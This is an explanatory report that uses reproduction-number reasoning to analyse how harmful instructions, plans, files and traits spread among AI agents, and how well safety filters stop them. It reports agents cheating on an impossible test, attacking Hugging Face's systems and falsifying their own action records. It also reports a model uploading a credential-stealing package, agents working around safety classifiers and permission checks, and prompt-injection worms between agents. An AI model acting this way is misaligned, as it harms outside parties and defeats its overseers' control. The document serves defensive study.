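An instruction can spread between agents without new hardware or a large file. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents. OpenClaw had over 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if the instruction survived a restart, took effect again and led the agent to pass it on.

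The researchers ran 2,250 trials on isolated machines, covering five language models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful action. Infection succeeded in 63% of trials. The rate was highest, at 82%, when the instruction travelled in add-on software that agents recommended to one another. An infected agent could make several attempts on the same target, so these figures are success rates per contact, not per message.

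Chains continued for up to five hops. They weakened mainly because the models reworded the instruction as they passed it on, until it no longer worked. Passing on a reference instead, such as a recommendation for the same add-on, avoids this loss. The design of the channel therefore affects both whether the first handover succeeds and how quickly later ones deteriorate.

Zhang and colleagues also projected how an infection would spread among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, that 74% to 96% of these contacts succeed, and that operators clean either 5% or 50% of infected agents per cycle. Each infected agent would therefore infect 3.7 to 4.8 others per cycle while uninfected agents are plentiful. At the 63% success rate from the trials, it would infect 3.2.

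The total over an infection's lifetime, m, depends on the cleaning rate. If operators clean agents at the end of each cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average at the 5% rate and two at the 50% rate. With a steady supply of uninfected contacts, m is then 74 to 96 at the 5% rate and 7.4 to 9.6 at the 50% rate, so containment would require between 86% and 99% recall on every handover.

These values depend on the assumption of five contacts per cycle, which the infection trials did not test. If each agent met only one new agent per cycle and operators cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, m would be 1.5 to 1.9. If each agent met a new one only every two cycles, m would be 0.7 to 1, and most or all chains would die out. Agents that kept talking to the same few partners would also run out of uninfected ones.

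OpenClaw already has a control that isolates what an agent can change, and it stopped the infection completely in the tests. None of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had it switched on. The control works like a vaccine, and at an m of 7.4 about 86% of agents would need it for every chain to die out. The researchers found similar infection rates on Hermes Agent, which was developed independently, and this suggests that the weakness isn't specific to OpenClaw.

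### Continuing another agent's unsafe work

An agent may also adopt an unsafe plan that no attacker designed to spread. To measure how readily this happens, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent built RogueHandoff-20, a test with 20 tasks in which an agent can take a prohibited action. For each task, they used a model with its safeguards removed to write the beginning of an unsafe attempt, including its reasoning and the action it was about to take. They then inserted this into another agent's context, the text that the agent works from, and told that agent to continue.

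The four model set-ups with a reported comparison took a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases on normal tasks and in 40–95% after receiving the unsafe work. When the researchers asked directly for the same harmful action, the rates were 5 to 45 percentage points lower than with the inherited work. An agent that would refuse a request may therefore carry it out when it appears as a task already in progress. The recorded harm includes only new actions by the receiving agent, not the unsafe text written by the first model.

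Wu and colleagues relate this to spread with the formula

R = dq

Here d is the average number of other agent sessions that one affected session exposes to its plan, and q is the chance that an exposed session adopts the plan and becomes a source itself. If q were 40%, R would exceed one when an affected session exposed more than 2.5 others on average. If q were 95%, an average of just over one would be enough. Self-correction lowers d, because a session that abandons the plan early exposes fewer others.

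RogueHandoff-20 measures whether an agent acts on an unsafe plan, but q counts only agents that also pass the plan on. If 80% of exposed agents act on a plan and only a tenth of those write it where others will read it, q is 8% and d has to exceed 12.5. The method of exposure may also exaggerate q, because an agent that finds unsafe reasoning in its own working context has more reason to treat it as settled than one that reads the same reasoning in a stranger's message.

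Wu and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an autonomous cascade. They wrote the unsafe plans with a modified model, chose who received them, tested one recipient at a time and did not pass any recipient's output to another agent. Their separate test of hidden channels between evaluation environments did not involve an AI model. The results make a cascade plausible but do not measure d or the chance of onward transmission.

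The normal tasks also reveal little about how often unsafe plans arise. If each set-up attempted each of the 20 tasks once, finding no unsafe plans would be compatible with a true rate as high as 14% or as low as one in a million. A company that runs millions of sessions would have many seeds at the higher rate and almost none at the lower one.

### The message board of July 2026

The best-documented case of agents joining one another outside a designed experiment is the unauthorised message board at OpenAI. On 8 July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,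 and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices.

The test's developers had unintentionally made an estimated 30–40% of the tasks impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that they could see other agents' activity in a software repository they all used, and one of them started the board there on the evening of 8 July. This partly explains how the agents found each other, which Wu and colleagues had left open. More than 50 of the board's roughly 1,200 participants joined within a few hours.

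The agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and they concluded that the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, held useful clues. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. After a second agent reproduced it and posted the result, hundreds abandoned other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part in all. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined, though some may have joined only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but reasoned that it would help the group.

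A few agents had disproportionate influence. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it, directly or through others. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%, but even 17% is a large share for one agent to reach.

Some behaviours spread much further than others among the same readers. Over 90% of the board's established members had joined the attack, but only about 7% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined used a technique, also developed by agents on the board, for falsifying the record of their own actions. A single R for the board would hide this difference, because the chance of adoption depended on what a message proposed and what the reader stood to gain.

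The attack's decline does not show that it had fallen below the threshold by itself. A large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, ended around the start of 12 July for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI had switched off its cyberattack filters during the test. METR thinks these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

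### Contagion or common causes

Agents can behave alike without influencing one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal OpenAI model. They had similar tasks, used the same repository and had the same reason to cheat. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to this model's use of misaligned strategies on difficult tasks. If so, many agents might have started cheating without a message from another agent.

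The early history of the board supports this in part. Agents had started a different board on the same repository about five hours earlier, and OpenAI says that its agents had been using such boards in training since May. So the tendency to set up or look for a board probably came from the model and its circumstances. The rising number of participants is only weak evidence of contagion, because OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and new arrivals can produce an epidemic-like curve even if each one acts independently.

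The attack is harder to explain without contagion. Agents that had been working on other projects changed course soon after a particular result appeared on the board, and they used passwords and methods that only a few had discovered. Most would have lacked the means to take part without the board, though common causes may explain why nearly all were willing. METR also notes that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which could have made them treat messages from strangers as instructions.

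An experiment could separate the two by launching identical agents on identical tasks, giving only a random half access to the board, and comparing how the two halves behaved. No such comparison exists for July 2026. The 90% figure also applies only to agents that had found the board and stayed, a small minority of the tens of thousands launched. Agents with solvable tasks might have been much less willing to join.

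If the agents mostly influenced one another, a filter that caught the first posts about the attack could have prevented hundreds of others from joining. If common causes were enough to make each agent join on its own, filtering the messages would have done little. A filter on the agents' individual actions would then have reduced the harm only in proportion to the share of harmful actions it caught.

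METR's data cover over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but they do not settle how far the agents influenced one another. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran the same model. The investigators found errors in this analysis and expect that others remain. The counts of participants and messages are more reliable than any reconstruction of who persuaded whom.

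### Which values of R are known

The table also includes the experiment on unsupported claims in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, which estimated R directly.

| What spreads | What researchers observed | Status of R |
|---|---|---|
| A whole model, between servers (Air and colleagues) | 0–72% success per easy target, counting refusals; 30–60 minutes per copy | Unknown: each copy had one target |
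| A worm in a 33-machine network (Guan and colleagues) | About 39% success per attempt; 20.4 machines over 5.1 generations | Above 1 in the test, with average growth of roughly 1.5 per generation; unknown elsewhere |
| A small model on household devices (Zhou and Freeman) | All eight devices in four of five trials, with a larger model doing the work | Unknown; projected doubling time of days |
| An instruction among OpenClaw agents (Zhang and colleagues) | 63% success per contact; up to five hops | Projected: 3.7–4.8 new infections per cycle; m of 7.4–96 with cleaning |
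| An unsafe plan inserted into an agent's context (Wu and colleagues) | Harm in 40–95% of cases, against 0–5% on normal tasks | Unknown: no onward transmission tested |
| Joining the attack on Hugging Face (METR) | Over 90% of 533 established board members | Unknown: contagion not separated from common causes |
| Unsupported claims among agents | Spread on two network shapes with no defence | Measured in the test: 0.86 on a ring, 1.21 with a few hubs |

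## Harmful files, prompts and models passed on by people and by training

An image or a text file can have an R because people save and share it, even though it cannot contact anyone or start another copy of itself. What counts as a copy depends on the item.

| What spreads | What counts as a copy | Who makes it | Filters after the first leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive image | A saved or posted file | Anyone who saves, forwards or reposts it | Some platforms check uploads; nothing checks private storage |
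| Malicious code package | An upload or an installation | Whoever publishes it, and systems that install it | The public repository's scanners |
| Persona prompt | A chat or agent that runs the persona | A user who pastes in the text, or an agent that copies its own instructions | Those of each AI company whose model runs it; none on a private machine |
| Modified open-weight model | A saved set of weights, or a new model built from it | Anyone who downloads, alters or re-uploads it | The hosting site's checks; none on a private machine |
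| Trait in training data | A model that has acquired the trait | A developer who trains on another model's outputs | Data filters, which may find nothing to remove |

Many of these copies are passed on without being checked. The filter at the source is then the only one, and the number of outbreaks stays proportional to its leak rate.

### A low average and a few huge cascades

A cascade is a post and all the reposts that descend from it. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, traced about a billion cascades that began on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012, all of them links to news, videos, pictures or petitions. The average cascade had 1.3 posts, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100. Original posts and reposts by the original poster's direct followers made up about 99% of all posts.

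A mean cascade size of 1.3 implies, by the formula 1/(1 − m), that each post led to an average of m = 0.23 new ones. If the number of new posts from each post followed a Poisson distribution with that same average, a cascade of 100 posts would occur less than once in 10^30 cascades, but Goel and colleagues found 219,855 of them.

Much of the difference comes from audience size. If one follower in a thousand reposts a picture, an account with 200 followers produces 0.2 reposts on average and an account with a million produces 1,000. The same picture's R therefore depends on who posts it.

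Goel and colleagues studied how large cascades grow by measuring their *structural virality*, the average number of steps between two posts in a cascade when each repost is linked to its source. It is about two if everyone reposts from the same account, and higher if the item passes through many rounds of sharing. Even among pictures and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median was below three, so most of a typical hit's reposts came from one large broadcast. Petitions, which probably had fewer large accounts to promote them, had a median between seven and eight. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports a similar pattern on the Chinese platform Weibo, where the median fell from 2.26 to 2.05 once cascades passed 3,000 posts.

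In the simulation that best matched the Twitter data, a user with an average number of followers passed an item to about 0.5 others. The simulated network had 25 million users and a few enormous hubs, and the threshold for wide spread on such a network is close to zero. An average R of 0.5 could therefore produce both the many items that died out and the few that spread widely, although the simulation did not reproduce the full variety of cascade shapes.

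An operator who measured an R of 0.23 still has reason to filter reposts, even though m is already below one, because one popular account can deliver a harmful file to thousands of people in a single step. The filter has to catch the file before that happens, and the average R does not show how likely such a repost is.

The 0.23 is probably also too low. It leaves out sharing by email or on other sites, which can make an item that returns to Twitter look like an original post. The data contain about 1.2 billion posts of 622 million different items, so the average would be 0.48 if every later appearance of an item descended from its first. Goel and colleagues found similar patterns for long hashtags, which rarely spread outside Twitter, so the missing shares may not affect their conclusions about the shape of cascades. A bigger problem with using the figure is that social media feeds now show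 people many posts from accounts they don't follow.

### Whether AI-made items spread further

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that AI-generated misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter) received about 16% more reposts than other misleading posts, after adjusting for differences such as topic and sentiment. This implies only a small change in R. Below the threshold, a post leads to m/(1 − m) reposts on average, so 16% more reposts would raise m from 0.23 to 0.26, or from 0.9 to 0.91.

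The posts in that study had more than 168 billion views and 115 million reposts, or about one repost for every 1,500 views. At that rate, each repost would have to bring about 1,500 more views for a post to keep spreading through reposts.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) defined viral posts as the 1% with the most reposts, likes and replies each month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral misinformation images as among misinformation images in general, and the figure for video was 1.25. Yet participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) were less willing to share a post the more they believed that AI had made it, although they would share well-crafted items even when they suspected AI. Both findings could be true if many viewers fail to recognise AI images, or if people mostly post the striking ones.

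*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) reports much larger differences among 5,660 Reddit posts grouped into 1,804 cascades. Cascades averaged 2.6 posts for misinformation without AI images, 5.1 for AI images without misinformation, and 27 for the two combined. But automatic classifiers assigned these labels, and the misinformation labels matched those of human reviewers only about 80% of the time. If one flagged post is enough to label a whole cascade, large cascades are also more likely to receive both labels by mistake.

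These cascades can't show how the images spread, either. When a post had no recorded source, Chauhan and colleagues linked it to the post made immediately before it, which turns a broadcast into a chain. In all three groups, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if every cascade were a single chain.

All of this evidence concerns public posts. People who trade illegal images often do so in private groups, where R could be very different.

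### Files that nobody can recall

When a site removes a file, it stops new downloads but leaves the copies people have already saved. Unless they delete those copies, the number of people who have the file can only rise.

Suppose somebody uploads a model with its safeguards removed, and the hosting site takes it down after 10,000 downloads. If one in 10,000 people who download it uploads it again, and each new upload also gets 10,000 downloads, each removed upload leads on average to one new upload. The number of public copies stays level, while the number of people who have the model grows by 10,000 each round. If the site instead removed each upload after 1,000 downloads, m, the average number of new uploads per removed upload, would be 0.1. The uploads would soon stop, though people who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

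A saved file can last for decades, so its R can exceed one even if people rarely share it. If each holder passes the file on once every 20 years on average, and the file lasts longer than that, each holder produces more than one new holder. But the number of holders would take about 14 years to double, so R alone makes the spread look more urgent than it is. For long-lived files, an operator also needs to know the growth rate, which a messaging service can lower by limiting forwarding, for example.

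Old files do reappear. In Chauhan and colleagues' data, cascades labelled as both AI-made and misinformation lasted 19 months on average. Anyone who holds a modified model can also use it to produce new harmful outputs that the original developer's filter never checks, so one leaked model can supply seeds for new cascades indefinitely.

### A malicious package that was public for an hour

A harmful file can do lasting damage even if it is removed quickly. In one of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had downloaded and run it.

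One of the systems that installed the package was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the scanner's access credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database. Removing the package from PyPI could not stop the model from using credentials it already had.

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to examine them. The 15 installations are therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary users would have installed the package. Multiplying them by 240 would also give a wrong estimate for ten days online, because these companies examine a new package soon after it appears and then stop.

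As far as is known, none of the 15 systems passed the package on, so in the Twitter study's terms the upload was a small broadcast with no second generation. When R is zero, the harm depends on the number of uploads and on what each installation exposes. The model published three versions of the package and was preparing another when the session ended. Anthropic later tested several models in a simulated version of the task. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If those rates carried over to real systems, the newer models would produce fewer than half as many seeds. Anthropic ran the original test without the cybersecurity filters it uses on released models, so the incident was not a filter miss.

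Many malicious packages may reach almost nobody. Security Point Break (2026) describes one, apparently written with AI help, that was uploaded in May 2026 to npm, a repository for JavaScript software. Researchers at the security firm OX saw it send out data in about seven sessions, most of which were probably the attacker's own tests. A malicious version of a popular package could reach far more systems, because many systems install updates automatically. If the code also used stolen accounts to publish itself in other packages, each installation could lead to further uploads, and R could rise above one.

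### Persona prompts

A persona prompt is text that makes a chatbot take on a character. In 2025, contributors to AI safety forums described chatbot personas that encouraged users to save these prompts, paste them into new chats and post them for others to try. A persona that persuades its users to do this can spread even if it harms them.

A persona's reproduction number, R, depends on whether one counts chats or users. A user who opens the same persona in 100 chats has made 100 copies but may not have introduced it to anyone else. If one counts users, R is the average number of people who take up the persona from each existing user, and it could be below one even while the number of chats is growing.

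By 2026, the forum discussion had turned to agents that might copy themselves without a user's help. Such an agent would copy its instructions and memory files to a rented server and keep running there, still calling a commercial model. One contributor called this a self-replicating personality, to distinguish it from a self-replicating model, which has to copy its own weights. The agent's files are small, so copying them is faster and less conspicuous than copying a whole model. But every copy depends on an AI company, which can check each request and close the account. Unlike a saved image, a persona prompt has an effect only when a model processes it, so a filter that missed it once has many more chances to catch it.

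Sceptics doubted that agents could manage even this, because agents still struggled to pass the tests that websites use to block bots and to open accounts with cloud companies. They also expected that failed attempts would give defenders an early warning. Another participant was more alarmed, because no single company could shut down an agent that could switch between companies or fall back on an open-weight model. The contributor who had drawn the distinction put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by people. This contributor thought many lineages might die out, depending on how well copies hid from AI companies and whether altered copies worked as well as the originals.

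One reason for less concern was that open-weight models were poor at long tasks. That reason is weaker now, because an open-weight model in experiments by Air and colleagues completed three handovers between servers without human help. The obstacles to opening accounts and paying for servers would still lower R. Participants in the discussion did not estimate R and acknowledged that little analysis existed.

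### Traits that pass through clean-looking training data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data that never mention them, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher that it loves, for example, wolves, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and trained the student on the rest. In one set-up, the trained student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

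A filter that checks each answer separately misses the signal because it lies in patterns across many answers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed this by replacing the teacher's lists with artificial ones that matched them only in how often each number appeared. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in one family of small models and 5–36% in another. Checking the whole dataset's statistics might therefore detect some of the signal, if the developer had a clean dataset for comparison.

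Abilities can pass this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 44% after it was trained on a more capable teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on a different base model did not improve.

How much this affects R depends on which models can learn from which. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences passed between two model families in either direction, and none rose by more than 1.3 percentage points. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. In their tests, it disappeared when they trained all of a student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on. It also mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

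Tang and colleagues' results weaken this objection without removing it. They found transfer with full training, and between models with different starting values, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the target animal more than every comparison student did. In one family, 97% of students passed this test when teacher and student were the same model, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those that passed. Between models of different designs, 14% passed, with a median increase of 2.5 points. A developer can therefore weaken this route considerably by choosing a teacher with a different base model, even when no filter can find the trait.

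In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each model was a fresh copy of the same base, trained only on number lists from the model before it. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the first teacher to 56% in its student and 21% in the tenth generation. The untrained base never mentioned owls in 300 answers. In the last five steps, students kept an average of 93% of their teacher's rate.

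Each model trained only one other, so the experiment measured how well the trait lasts but not its R. If every model in those later generations had trained two students, the total amount of the trait would have grown by a factor of about 1.9 per generation, even as it weakened in each model. Vo and colleagues selected two of their three chains because those teachers' outputs passed the format filter unusually often, so a typical chain might fade faster. They also studied a harmless trait and trained each new model from the same base, which real developers may not do. In work they cite by Roe and colleagues on repeated fine-tuning, seven traits mostly faded or held steady, and the rare runs that strengthened a trait also made the model's writing worse.

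A test may also miss a trait that a model still has. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the first teachers' direction. A developer who tested the models only without those instructions would have concluded that they were free of the trait.

### AI work that shapes the next generation

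In 2026, the non-profit research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of a broader kind of transmission. The model divides the AI work that goes into building new AI systems into cooperative work, which tends to produce systems that support human oversight, and uncooperative work, which tends to produce systems that resist it. Each kind produces more of itself, but cooperative work also creates some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers find and fix part of the uncooperative work, while new kinds of failure and deliberate evasion make the rest harder to detect.

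Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. The share would settle just under 10% if leakage were half as large, if uncooperative work reproduced about 30% less effectively than cooperative work, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective.

While the uncooperative share is small, its effective reproduction number, relative to the growth of AI work as a whole, is roughly

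m = k(1 − c)

where k is how well uncooperative work reproduces compared with cooperative work, and c is the share of it that existing fixes stop. EleutherAI's central assumption is k = 1, so any working fixes keep m below one. Leakage nevertheless keeps supplying seeds. If fixes stopped 30% of uncooperative work, m would be 0.7, and each seed that got through would lead to about 3.3 units of uncooperative work in total. At k = 1.5, m would be 1.05, and the uncooperative share would grow even without further leakage.

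The 25% figure depends on assumptions that EleutherAI calls weakly supported. The model treats all AI misbehaviour as self-propagating, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a fraction is, the uncooperative pool stays small. The model also holds k and the leakage rate constant and assumes that fixes never suppress cooperative work by mistake. But it also gives all uncooperative work the same ability to reproduce. If some kinds reproduce much better, they could come to dominate, which EleutherAI warns could greatly increase the risk. EleutherAI therefore asks researchers to estimate the reproduction numbers of uncooperative behaviours through every known channel, including subliminal learning, data poisoning and autonomous replication.

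## What recall filters reach and how well it can be known

Whether existing filters are good enough for a given R depends on how much they miss. Developers have measured the miss rate for some filters, mostly on requests for help with weapons or hacking, where a single answer can do harm without spreading.

### What developers have measured

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from January 2025, refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that judges each answer together with the request that led to it. Running in the background in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic.

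To measure how often the filters missed harmful answers, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get weapons information out of a model. The researchers had not trained the filters on any of these testers' work. They set each filter to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. One filter, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, let a harmful answer through in about 1.4% of attempts. Adding a separate AI classifier lowered this rate further, though the researchers chose how to weight the two classifiers using the same exchanges they tested them on.

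The 1.4% is an attack success rate, which can be lower than the leak rate because some attempts fail even without a filter. If only half of the attempts would have produced a harmful answer without the filter, the filter missed 2.8% of those.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 judge its own conversations after each answer. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures equal recall only if the stronger classifier makes no mistakes. If that classifier flags 80% of harmful conversations and nothing else, the true recall of self-assessment ranges from about 62%, if it catches none of the harmful conversations the classifier misses, to 82%, if it catches them all. It probably catches some, since the paper reports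 that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

A filter for agents also has to check their actions. In Yang's tests, one AI judge had 89.5% recall, but fixed rules had only 47.1% in areas they did not target.

Agents also need protection from instructions hidden in the material they read. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model on an external benchmark of such instructions. A robust model seldom obeys them, which lowers R. This robustness is separate from a detector's recall. If a model obeys one hidden instruction in ten and a detector independently misses one in ten, only one in a hundred takes effect.

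Recall can be misleading for scanners in package repositories. PyPI's systems caught the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded, but only after 15 outside systems had installed it. A scanner that eventually finds every malicious package has perfect recall on uploads, yet it may not have stopped any of the early installations. One catch is also very little evidence about a scanner's recall, since even a scanner that catches only 5% of malicious packages has a 5% chance of catching any given one.

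### False alarms when danger is rare

Suppose one message in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches every dangerous message but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous message, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged message would work for about 17 hours per true case. The number of false alarms per true case would fall to about 500 at the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, and rise to about 10,000 at the 1% setting of self-assessment. Self-assessment also gives each conversation a priority score, which helps reviewers decide where to begin.

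Automatic blocking needs no reviewer, but each false alarm denies a user an answer. A filter with a low average false-alarm rate can still over-block heavily in particular fields. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam and 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level test.

Fable 5 had a similar problem. When its filters block a request, a weaker model can answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted fallbacks as failures. The filters must therefore have blocked more than a third of these questions. The score on the testers' overall index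 fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing.

If each command has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, an agent that issues 1,000 commands has a 63% chance of at least one needless block. An operator who finds this intolerable may loosen the filter, which raises m.

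Checking in two stages saves compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier that uses more. The system refuses fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges sent on. The second classifier never checks the rest, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the share of dangerous exchanges that the first classifier sends on.

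The number of false alarms per true case also falls as an outbreak grows. If dangerous messages rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, the same 0.1% false-alarm rate produces only one false alarm per true case. Alarms are least informative early in an outbreak, when stopping a chain would be easiest.

### Why the last misses cost the most

A filter usually gives each item a score, and the operator sets the threshold for blocking. The dangerous items that get through mostly resemble harmless ones, so lowering the threshold to catch them also blocks many harmless items with similar scores.

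To see how false positives increase as the leak rate falls, suppose the scores of harmless and dangerous items follow two normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width. The curves are far enough apart that 99% recall comes with a 0.1% false-positive rate. Each row of the table uses a threshold low enough to halve the previous row's leak rate.

| Leak rate | Misses per 1,000 dangerous items | False alarms per million harmless items |
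|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2,250 |
| 0.25% | 2.5 | 4,530 |
| 0.125% | 1.25 | 8,350 |

The first halving catches five more dangerous items and adds 1,250 false alarms. The last catches 1.25 more and adds 3,820, which is about 12 times as many false alarms per extra catch. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the number of false alarms per extra catch rises in this way whenever the remaining misses look more and more like ordinary traffic.

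Halving the leak rate may be worthwhile even when it is hard to achieve, if outputs multiply. At R = 150, lowering the leak rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces m from 1.5 to 0.75, which rules out an outbreak in the simple model. Halving it again to 0.25% only shortens the chains, from four copies per seed to 1.6.

Anthropic adjusts how much its filters block by changing what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the filters block as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. With a larger margin, more of the requests that count as misses are probably harmless. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's filters, and the US government restricted access to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so,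 the filter missed something it was set to block but nothing especially dangerous, and its recall on dangerous requests could be higher than its recall on everything it should block.

A better classifier can miss less harmful content without producing more false positives, because it separates the scores of harmful and harmless content more clearly. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. Fable 5.1's filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

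### How many trials it takes

A filter with leak rate ε catches all of n independent dangerous items with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is close to e^(−nε). This probability is 5% when nε is about 3. If a test of n items produces no misses, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that

ε < 3/n

Showing that a filter leaks less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, meaning trials without a miss. Smaller values of R require far fewer. At R = 20, where the leak rate must stay below 5%, 59 are enough, and at R = 100, 299 are enough. But a filter at the source that may miss only one dangerous file in 10 million would need 30 million clean trials, far more than human testers could carry out.

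Good filters often fail such tests. A filter with a true leak rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. The tester could instead run 20,000 trials and allow up to 12 misses. This gives the same 95% confidence, and the same filter would pass about 79% of the time.

The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 trials consist of 100 variants of each of 30 ideas, and the filter catches either every variant of an idea or none, the tester has in effect run 30 trials. The bound is then about 10%, too weak even for R = 20.

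Even a very large test can find too few successful attacks to measure a filter's leak rate precisely. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past Cunningham and colleagues' final system, over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious attack, defined as one that answered at least six of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. That is about five per million attempts, but because it rests on a single event, the 95% upper bound is 24 per million. The previous generation of filters had 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or none about 12% of the time, so the new system is probably better, but these counts alone don't establish it.

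Five in a million is not a leak rate either, because the attempts include all the failures on the way to a working attack. Someone who has found a working attack can use it again, so the relevant figure for them is how often it works when repeated, which could be most of the time.

Reading random samples of live traffic is an impractical way to measure a filter's recall when dangerous messages are rare. If one message in a million is dangerous and the filter misses 1% of those, only about one message in 100 million is a miss. A reviewer would have to read about 300 million messages for a 95% chance of finding one. At that rate, the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for incidents would contain about five misses.

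A company can have AI monitors search instead, but they also miss cases. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely starting other agents with those checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. If the monitor catches only half of them, the true rate is twice the observed one. A filter that depends on permission checks also doesn't cover an agent started without them, so even a rare case can matter if that agent can start others.

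### Attacks outside the test set

The 3/n bound applies only to dangerous items like those in the test. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This is good evidence about that technique. Before the report, even a very large test set could have shown no misses if it didn't include the technique.

An earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' system had this problem. Paid testers made 569,000 attempts and found no universal attack, meaning one that draws detailed answers to all the target questions. If those attempts had been independent samples of everything attackers might try, the 3/n rule would have put the rate of such attacks below about five per million. Expert testers outside the programme then found universal attacks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The original testers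 might never have found these attacks, even with more attempts.

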